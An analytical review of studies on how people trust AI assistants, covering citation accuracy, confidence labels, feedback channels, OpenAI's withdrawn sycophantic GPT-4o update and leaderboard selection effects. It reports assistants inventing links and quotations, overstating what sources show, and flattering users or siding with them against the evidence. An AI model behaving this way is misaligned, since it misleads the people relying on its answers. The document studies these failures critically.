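For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues paid 303 people in March 2024 to ask ten questions each on the researchers' question-answering website. ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, as small numbers that showed a web address when hovered over. For some of those who saw citations, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. For the rest, the researchers picked addresses at random from earlier participants' searches, so an answer about volcanoes might cite a page about mortgages.

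People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read results for nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults, and rated how accurate, believable and trustworthy they seemed. The text came from AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. Adding links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. The effect of links was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects.

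The two experiments had different results on whether bad links raise trust as much as good ones, probably because they used different kinds of bad link. Readers can tell from the address that a page about mortgages is off topic, but they have to click on an invented address on a government website to find out that it's fake. Assistants' bad citations are usually on the right subject, so Li and Aral's result is probably the better guide to everyday use.

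### Who opens the links

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment used the mouse to check citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%). More than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. Participants gave significantly lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked.

Participants chose what to check, and people tend to check what they already doubt, so checking may not have lowered trust even though that wording suggests it did. Suppose people rate their trust in 1,000 answers, giving 5 out of 10 to the 200 that look doubtful and 8 to the 800 that look fine. If they then check 60 of the doubtful answers and 40 of the others without changing any ratings, the checked answers average 6.2 and the unchecked ones 7.5. Ding and colleagues' own theory predicts this pattern because it draws on Annette Baier's idea that people monitor those they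 don't trust.

To measure how checking citations affects trust, researchers would have to choose answers at random and get people to open the links. They would also have to report results separately for pages that support the answer and pages that are irrelevant, because averaging the two could hide both effects. A useful check should raise trust in the first case and lower it in the second.

People seem to rarely open links on commercial assistants too. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and to judge whether the answers were accurate. Even with that instruction, the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were only about 22% and 12%, both on ChatGPT. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 on most systems,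 and was high even for some with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, which date from July 2025, but the low rates agree with the larger experiment.

Users who ignore an assistant's links may still check its answers elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six questions with help from a chatbot set up to be wrong on half of the questions. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 visited none. The chatbot's own links accounted for about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited, so people who wanted to check usually ran their own search.

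Nearly three-quarters of the participants therefore checked either on every question or on none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether participants checked, so their checking was poorly targeted at its mistakes.

Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate either, possibly because a quick search could easily confirm the chatbot's mistakes. For each question, the researchers had deliberately used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a whole genus. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who checked the sources did get better at telling when they could rely on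 an AI, though they still relied on it too much.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment in its literature review and reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI assistants at least monthly. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, and 14 people said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online, followed by reviewing the assistant's sources. These are self-reports, and the recorded behaviour suggests that many people who say they verify answers some of the time rarely do.

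### Whether the sources support the claims

Unopened links would still be useful if they nearly always led to pages that supported the answer. Some don't lead anywhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, two of which were deep research agents, meaning systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, which suggests that the pages had never existed. (The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these may have been genuine.)

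A Google deep research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the most links, 113 per question, and had the highest share that appeared to be invented. Link reliability also varied by subject. In a second test, 4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for mathematics questions failed, compared with 17% for medical questions.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program for testing links and let them correct their answers before finishing. This brought the share of failed links below 1% for all three. A smaller model kept proposing links that the program had already rejected. But the program tests only whether a page opens, not whether its content matches the answer.

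Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, went on to test whether the cited pages supported the claims. They had 14 models write research reports, split the reports into sentences and retrieved the page behind each citation. Their software recorded whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for four of the models:

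| Model | Link opened | Page on the subject | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Among the leading companies' models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest. For GPT-5.4, nearly half of the citations led to a working page on the right subject that, in the judge's view, did not support the claim. A reader who opens such a link and glances at the headline will probably be reassured. To check whether the page supports the claim, she has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer, which takes much longer.

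Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations supported their claims less often when the models were allowed to search more. As the limit on search tool uses rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, though the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that a model with more material to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page.

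The support rates are probably too low in absolute terms. The judge gave no credit when it was uncertain, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. They also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page when deciding whether it was on the subject. If it saw the same extract when judging support, it would have marked any fact further down the page as missing.

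The sample may also be smaller than reported. Onweller and colleagues say they used 130 queries, but the share of queries on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of 1/30, such as 83.3% (25/30) or 96.7% (29/30). No whole number out of 130 gives either figure, so each model may have answered only 30 queries. The researchers work for PwC, a consultancy that makes none of these models but advises companies on using AI. Their scoring choices affected every model, so these choices explain the low rates better than they explain the 38-point gap between the best and worst models in the table. The same choices could explain part of the decline with more searching, if longer reports contain more uncited sentences.

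*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines a subtler fault in newer systems, "smoothing", which means drawing a firmer or broader conclusion than the cited documents warrant. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the report's sources for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. Another model then sorted the evidence by topic and scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

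In one example, a report concluded that a newer method of generating images looked more promising than an older one. It cited a paper in which people preferred the newer method's images, but a table in the same paper showed that method scoring lower than the older one on a standard test. A checker who looked only for supporting evidence in the paper would have accepted the conclusion.

Scores of 3 or more indicate conclusions that could materially mislead a reader. Across four sets of research questions, two versions of GPT-5.6 got such scores on 23% to 32% of their conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 on 45% to 54% and Gemini's deep research agent on 85% to 93%. Scores of 5, which include outright invention, were rare in all of them. The OpenAI models did best here, whereas the Claude models had the best support rates in Onweller and colleagues' test. The two tests used different model versions,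 and Onweller and colleagues' test rewards copying facts accurately while this one rewards stating conclusions cautiously.

Singha Roy and colleagues also scored with language models, so their percentages are no more certain than the PwC ones. They are more useful as evidence that current systems still have more than one kind of problem with support. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within each system the number of documents was almost unrelated to the amount of smoothing. This is little evidence that a report with more sources than its system usually cites is worse, and no evidence that it is better.

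### Borrowed standing

Suppose an assistant recommends a dose of a blood-pressure drug and cites a page from a national health service. The reader may know nothing about the assistant's record on drugs, but she knows that the health service employs pharmacists, that doctors read its pages, and that somebody would complain about a wrong dose. The citation leads her to extend some of her trust in the health service to the assistant's answer, although only the health service earned that trust under public correction.

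The answer deserves this extra trust when all of the following are true:

- The page exists and says what the answer claims, with the same conditions and degree of certainty.
- The source's good reputation covers the subject, so a health service is a good source on doses but not on house prices.
- The assistant has not passed over equally good sources that disagree.

The last condition is the hardest for a reader to check, because the cited page doesn't show what the assistant left out. For example, Ding and colleagues found their relevant citations by searching Google for the text of an answer ChatGPT had already written. A search like this tends to find pages that agree with the answer, and it may well find several if the answer is a popular misconception.

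One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought a link made it seem as if the assistant "actually went in and did research". But the assistant may not have opened the page it links to. One of the GPT-5.6 versions that Singha Roy and colleagues tested opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and presumably relied on search-result extracts for the rest. The number of links is also a poor sign of effort. When Ouyang and Narechania repeated their questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten references every time, probably because of a fixed setting.

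Human writers also misuse sources, but they are more likely to hear about it. If a newspaper misquotes the health service, the service's press office may call and the newspaper may have to print a correction. When an assistant misquotes the health service in a private chat, the service doesn't find out and so can't object. The reader may then blame the service for a mistake it never made.

How much trust a citation deserves depends on how often the cited page supports the answer. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time without a citation, and claims that the cited source really supports are right 98% of the time. If a share *s* of citations is sound, and answers with unsound ones are right as often as uncited answers, then an answer with a citation is right with probability

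0.98*s* + 0.80(1 − *s*).

This is 94% with *s* at 77%, the highest support rate in the table, and 87% with *s* at 39%, the lowest. (The other figures are invented.) So a reader is right to trust a cited answer somewhat more than an uncited one. But if she assumes every citation is sound, she trusts it at 98%, which is 4 to 11 points too high.

Opening the link corrects that average and also lets her trust some answers more than others, which she can't do based on unopened links alone. If she finds support, she can be 98% confident in the answer, and if she doesn't, her confidence should drop back to 80%.

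Links are useful mainly because they make claims easier to check, so showing the relevant passage beside the claim should help more than adding more links. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts for this reason, and liked to open them without leaving the chat. The interface would have to copy the passage directly from the page, since Rao and colleagues note that assistants sometimes invent quotations too.

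Apparent approval from other users can also affect trust. Li and Aral displayed a randomly generated percentage of "users who found this helpful" with some answers. People trusted answers with high percentages more than those with low ones, even though the percentages carried no information about the answers.

### What people take confidence to mean

A stated confidence level can guide trust without relying on anyone's reputation, but only if the user knows what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI daily or weekly, and showed them mock answers about a drug's side effects, some with a label such as "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident the assistant was, but they disagreed about what the number described, and several switched between interpretations during the interview.

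Suppose an answer makes 20 separate claims and carries the label "85% confident". The interviewees' readings would lead to quite different conclusions:

- If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, each claim must be about 99% likely to be true (assuming that all are equally likely and independent), and most such answers contain no mistake.
- If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, three of the claims are wrong.
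- If it is the share that comes from the cited source, the answer is only as good as the source.
- If it means that the assistant has already verified the answer, the user has no reason to check it herself.

A user needs an error rate to decide whether a check is worth her time. Only the first two readings give one, and their rates are very different. Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but their answers do show that a label can be accurate as the developer meant it and still mislead someone who reads it differently.

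A confidence label is of little use if it never varies, even if everyone understands it. An assistant that is right 80% of the time could accurately mark every answer "80% confident", but users wouldn't know which answers to check. If it marked half of them 95% and half 65%, and was right at those rates, users would know to check the 65% answers first.

### Whether the labels help

Warren and colleagues then tested several kinds of label on 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chat about a snake plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. Some answers had no label, while others had source icons or showed high or low confidence in words or numbers. Participants rated the answer and the assistant, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated the assistant again.

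The labels had small effects at first. The researchers had assigned high- and low-confidence labels without regard to whether the answers were right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence labels 3.77 and those with low-confidence labels 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the uninformative labels affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did.

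The experiment therefore shows that people respond to labels, but not whether accurate labels would help them. The two effects appeared to be independent, so adding them gives an estimate of what accurate labels would have done. If every right answer had carried a high-confidence label and every wrong answer a low one, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15. That would double the participants' resolution, but the average wrong answer would still be rated above the middle of the scale.

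Once participants knew whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer affected their trust. This makes sense, because they no longer needed the label to judge the answer. Learning that an answer was right raised trust in the assistant by about 0.45 points on average, and learning that it was wrong lowered it by 1.42. Most users of private chats never find out whether an answer was correct, so they may never revise their first impression.

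Trust fell furthest when an answer labelled with high confidence turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues see this as a reason for developers to make labels cautious. Part of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point, since high-confidence labels had made people more favourable. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own assistant, but the results don't make the labels look good. The researchers also recommend better explanations of what a confidence figure means.

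Li and Aral used orange to highlight text in which the AI had low certainty, and for some participants also used green to highlight high-certainty text. Both versions lowered trust compared with no highlighting, although the version with green lowered it less. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results, so it did not prompt them to investigate. If highlighting lowers trust in everything, it can help people who trust an assistant too much, but it does little to help them tell good passages from bad ones.

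Hedges in the text itself may work better. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on an assistant and helped people judge its answers more accurately. Warren and colleagues caution that people are very sensitive to how such phrases are worded. Tone can also influence people even when it has no bearing on accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed with a wrong answer more often when the chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!"

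### Hiding the doubtful parts

If an assistant can tell which parts of its answer are doubtful, it could leave them out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers worked. Participants imagined they were journalists and read four short biographies ChatGPT had written of little-known people. Human annotators had marked about 43% of the facts in these biographies as wrong.

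Participants saw either the original text or one of four altered versions, with the wrong facts highlighted, the correct facts highlighted, the wrong facts removed, or the wrong facts made vague. In the vague version, for example, a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move to another country in the 1950s. Participants then judged whether particular statements about each person were true, and could consult a Wikipedia page.

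| Version of the biography | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Correct facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing or blurring the wrong facts raised trust significantly compared with the other three versions. Trust moved in the right direction, because the shortened and vaguer biographies were more accurate. People who saw these versions also judged statements better than those who saw the wrong facts highlighted.

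Surprisingly, people who saw the highlights judged no better than those who read the original text, even though the highlights were as accurate as human annotators could make them. The highlight group did 12 points worse, and fewer of them opened the Wikipedia page (37%, against 58% of the other group), but both differences could be chance because each group had fewer than 30 people. Some people may not understand why an AI would display something it considers doubtful. Do and Geyer describe an earlier study in which participants wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes".

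The task made hiding wrong facts look better than it would in practice. Because the researchers had removed every wrong fact, participants could judge every statement correctly by accepting those that appeared in the biography and rejecting the rest. A real assistant would have to guess which of its facts were wrong. Suppose a biography has 34 facts, 15 of them wrong, and the assistant's filter removes 80% of the wrong facts and 10% of the correct ones. About 20 facts remain, including three wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 44% to 15%.

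The reader is better off on average, and she should trust the shorter biography more than the original. But she can't tell which three facts are wrong, and they are the mistakes the assistant was least able to detect. Highlighting would at least have shown her how much of the original the assistant had rated as doubtful. A developer that wants people to trust its assistant has a commercial reason to hide doubtful passages instead of marking them, even if its filter isn't good enough to justify that trust.

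## Where users' ratings and corrections go, and what they measure

Ratings can show a developer whether its users prefer answers that leave out doubtful passages. Users can also respond to an answer by arguing with the assistant, writing to the company, telling a journalist or going to court. Whether a complaint helps the next person who asks the same question depends on who receives it and what they can change.

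### From a complaint to the next user's answer

| Channel | Who sees it | What it can change | Does the next user benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction typed in the chat | The user, and perhaps the company | The rest of that conversation | Rarely |
| Thumbs rating | The company | Later models, through training and testing | Only if people rated the better answers higher |
| Report to the company | Company staff | One answer, a filter or a later model | If staff act on it |
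| Press coverage | The public | The answers that journalists criticised | Often, if she asks the same question |
| Legal demand | The company, and the public if it reaches court | Statements about the person complaining | If the company changes or blocks them |
| Outside audit | Anyone who reads it | Users' choices and developers' priorities | If either group acts on it |
| Preference leaderboard | The public | A model's rank, and later models | When she chooses a model, but not when she judges an answer |

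A correction typed in the chat usually affects only the rest of that conversation. Some assistants remember things about a user between chats, so the programmer with the shared lists might get `deepcopy` next time. Other users won't benefit unless the company trains a later model on her conversation. The company may do that if her settings allow it, but it then has to work out that she was right.

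A thumbs rating takes less effort and carries less information, since a thumbs-down could mean that the answer was false, rude or too long. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses these ratings to shape its models' behaviour. Each rating therefore has a small influence on future models but doesn't correct anything by itself. Ratings also depend on when users give them. If the programmer had rated the `copy()` answer on the day she got it, when her code seemed to work, she would probably have clicked thumbs-up.

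In a written report, a user can explain what was wrong, which gives the company's staff something to investigate. But other users can't read the report, and the person who sent it may never find out whether anything changed.

Press coverage puts more pressure on a company. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews had given misleading health information, including normal ranges for liver blood tests that ignored the patient's age and sex. Google then removed the summaries for some of the searches, but the newspaper found that slightly different wordings still produced them. This is the narrow kind of fix that Magnus warned about. Removing a summary also doesn't help people who already read and believed it. Journalists could at least repeat the searches and see similar summaries, which is harder with an answer from a private chat.

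A legal demand usually comes from the person an answer describes, not necessarily the person who asked for it. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The court considered OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and that the journalist had not believed the claim. The privacy of the chat limited the harm to Walters, but it also weakened his case because he could identify only one reader. European data protection law also entitles people to have false personal data corrected, but neither this nor a defamation suit helps with mistakes on technical subjects such as Python.

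Outside auditors can find faults that no single user would notice, because they put the same questions to many models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts where the top comment said the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

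An audit like this can change what users expect from assistants in general, but it can be out of date by the time it is published. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and *Science* published the article in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues want regulators to require such audits before release, when the results could still affect the product.

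### The ChatGPT update that early users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update is the best-documented case of users' ratings helping to make an assistant worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

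The company explains that one stage of training its models is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to a prompt and several "reward signals" score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

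The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

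Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could support their impression. It launched the model because of the users' response, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

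Users' ratings had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to launch. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings produces a more agreeable model, which will then score better in a trial that counts ratings. OpenAI needed evidence other than ratings, such as the testers' impressions or a direct measure of sycophancy.

Earlier ratings had helped to get the update launched, and it reached all users on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend the company monitored user feedback, among other things, and the update also caused a public backlash. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. So users helped to get the update withdrawn.

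OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. In its first statement, it had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with mistakes that users discover later, like the shared lists, but not with those they never discover. OpenAI is describing its own failure, and its account may make the problem sound easier to fix than it is. Still, it had little to gain by revealing that it had overruled its own testers, which makes that admission more believable.

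### How a wrong answer can win the vote

Ratings can reward a mistaken answer. For example, a programmer says she has used `copy()` to protect her nested lists and asks whether her code looks good. One answer praises the code. Another tells her that the copies still share their inner lists and that she needs to change the code. She may give the first answer the higher rating.

Suppose 20% of raters can tell that the first answer is wrong, and they all vote for the second. The other 80% can't tell, and 70% of them vote for the first because they prefer its praise. The wrong answer then wins with 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the votes.

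More generally, let *k* be the share of raters who can recognise the right answer and *a* the share of the others who prefer the agreeable one. The wrong answer wins when

(1 − *k*)*a* > 1/2.

If *a* is 70%, the right answer wins only if *k*, the share of raters who can recognise it, is more than about 29%. When people ask a question because they don't know the answer, *k* may well be lower.

Training on these votes spreads the mistake to every user, including the programmers who voted against the wrong answer. Suppose, as a simple rule, that each round of training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 56/44, or about 1.27. A model that starts by giving the wrong answer 10% of the time would give it 55% of the time after ten rounds and 93% after 20.

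A second signal could come from a program that runs the code on a nested list. If this signal alone would halve the odds of the wrong answer in each round, the two signals together multiply the odds by 0.64, and the wrong answer almost disappears. But if the developer weakens the second signal so that it divides the odds by only 1.2, the two together multiply them by 1.06, and the wrong answer becomes more common again. Real training is much more complicated, but OpenAI describes roughly this failure, in which the ratings had an effect because the signal opposing them had become too weak.

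Developers can check a model's code easily and reliably by running it. They have no equivalent test for advice about a quarrel with a sister, so to train a model to give such advice, they have to rely more on someone's opinion of the answers.

### Whether people trust a flattering assistant more

Cheng and colleagues followed up their audit with three preregistered experiments on disputes of this kind, involving 2,405 adults in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit's users. In the third, 800 people recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

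Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6% to 8% more trust in the approving AI's competence and 6% to 9% more in its integrity, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. These differences are modest; in the live chats, both kinds of trust rose by a little under half a point on a scale of about seven points.

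People seem to have taken an assistant's approval as a sign of both competence and good intentions. Manzini and colleagues distinguished trust in one from trust in the other. If an assistant approves of everything, its approval isn't good evidence of either.

The approval also affected how participants saw their disputes. After the live chats, those who had talked to the approving model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the approving one.

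For the live chats in their preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from dislike of a harsh assistant. The researchers had considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

Nobody judged who was right in the live chats about real disputes, so the approving model may sometimes have given the better answer. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that people reward bad answers, because the approving reply contradicted what Reddit's users had concluded. The gap in quality ratings was also larger for the imagined disputes, at 0.6 and 0.9 points, than in the live chats, at 0.5.

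In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Stanford (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, as saying that users are aware that models flatter them. Yet participants described approving models as "objective" or "fair" about as often as disapproving ones, so users may not recognise flattery in the answer they are reading.

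Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't show how many would have chosen the approving reply if they had seen both. Voters on public leaderboards compare two replies side by side, which might make flattery easier to notice when the other reply is critical.

### What a preference leaderboard measures

Chatbot Arena, since called LMArena and Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Hiding the names stops a company's reputation from influencing the vote. The resulting ranking is public, so it is one of the few ways users' judgements reach other users.

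The site turns votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which takes into account how strong a model's opponents were. On the usual scale, and ignoring ties, a model with score *R*₁ beats one with score *R*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64% of votes. If every question were like the one about the programmer's code, the flattering model would win 56% of votes and lead by about 42 points. If only one question in ten were like that and the models were otherwise equal, it would lead by about four points. Someone looking at the ranking couldn't tell whether a four-point lead came from flattery, better answers or chance.

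In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Picking the highest of many scores tends to select one that is too high by chance. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena replied that this advantage fades as new people vote on the released model. If a score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 unbiased votes would roughly halve the error. Arena estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected that a larger estimate in the paper came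 from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of random variation.

The operators have a good argument that new votes correct for luck, but new votes don't correct for a preference that voters share. If some of the 27 versions flatter people more and voters like it, the company will choose one of those, and the next 2,000 voters will confirm its choice. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the operators wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". It is positive for a user who wants an assistant that people enjoy using, but a user who wants to know which assistant is most often right about drug doses needs evidence from people who can check the doses.

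Companies can also learn what voters like from the contests themselves. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They also trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, which raised its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The result does suggest that a model can learn to do better at this kind of contest, possibly without improving at much else.

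Some of the dispute was about the definition of "open". Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The paper's estimate of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It gives another 29.7% for models whose developers publish the trained model but not everything used to build it. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The operators were defending their own site. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by the operators' first response, which he thought avoided the paper's point.

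In response to the criticism, Arena said it would state openly that any company may test several versions, mark which models it had retired, and label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, says the site records changes to its method in a public log. The operators did not adopt the researchers' first recommendation, to publish the score of every version a company tests.

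Even a fair leaderboard would have rather wide margins of error for some models. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, it scored 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that the margins were around 20 points or more, so the 15-point difference could easily be chance. A user who picks the higher-scoring of two models with close scores may not get a better one.

### What correcting a system does to the user's trust

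Giving feedback may also change the opinion of the person who gives it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked 153 people to review 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the results by hand. Some participants only said whether each result was right. Others also corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections.

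The system made 18 mistakes in every version of the experiment, but its accuracy over three rounds either rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when it was improving. The effect was fairly small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suspect that participants remembered the mistakes better because they spent time fixing them, while correct results needed only a quick confirmation.

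These two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system. In July 2026 the same researchers published *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which reports two new experiments and one that separated the effects of actions and beliefs. That experiment had 107 participants, including some from the 2020 study, and the system was always 80% accurate. Telling people that the system was learning from them had no detectable effect. Those who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed, but they did not trust it significantly less or give significantly lower estimates of its accuracy.

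The 2026 abstract nevertheless says that correcting the system lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The 2020 experiment supports this, but the new one does not clearly replicate it.

The other two experiments used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and showed the five words that had most influenced it. The participants were 144 online workers in one experiment and 94 computing students in the other. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decisions and rated its words, and some also chose better words. Neither level of feedback had a significant effect on participants' trust or their estimates of the program's accuracy.

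Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a system lowers trust when there is an objectively right answer, but not when the feedback is partly a matter of opinion, such as which words best identify a subject. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of that difference. Each passage still had a right answer, because it came from one of two books. The program also explained its decisions, while the face detector did not. With only about 30 to 50 people in each group, a modest loss of trust could have gone unnoticed.

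None of these systems was a chat assistant, and participants who gave feedback had to give it on every item. A ChatGPT user can ignore the thumbs buttons, and one who clicks thumbs-down has probably already lost some trust in the answer. Clicking may not reduce that trust much further, especially since it takes far less time than redrawing a box.

Participants in all three of the 2026 experiments also thought the system's accuracy was changing, though it stayed at 80% in every round. They thought the face detector was getting worse and the text program was getting better, whether or not they had corrected anything. The researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't recognise most of the individual mistakes. So a user who feels that her assistant has improved since last month could be wrong even on a subject she knows well.

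## Does a record of past answers predict the next one?

Suppose a public record covers 1,000 programming questions put to one assistant. It answered 95% of the 900 questions about popular tools correctly, but only half of the 100 about tools that few people use. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90.5%, which is 4.5 points too low for someone asking about a popular tool and 40.5 points too high for someone asking about a rarely used one.

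The difference matters to anyone who uses the record to decide what to check. If an undetected mistake wastes 20 minutes, and a three-minute check catches 80% of mistakes, checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 18.75%. The error rate in the record is 9.5%, so people with rare questions skip the check. Over 100 rare questions, they lose 1,000 minutes on average, compared with 500 if they had checked every answer.

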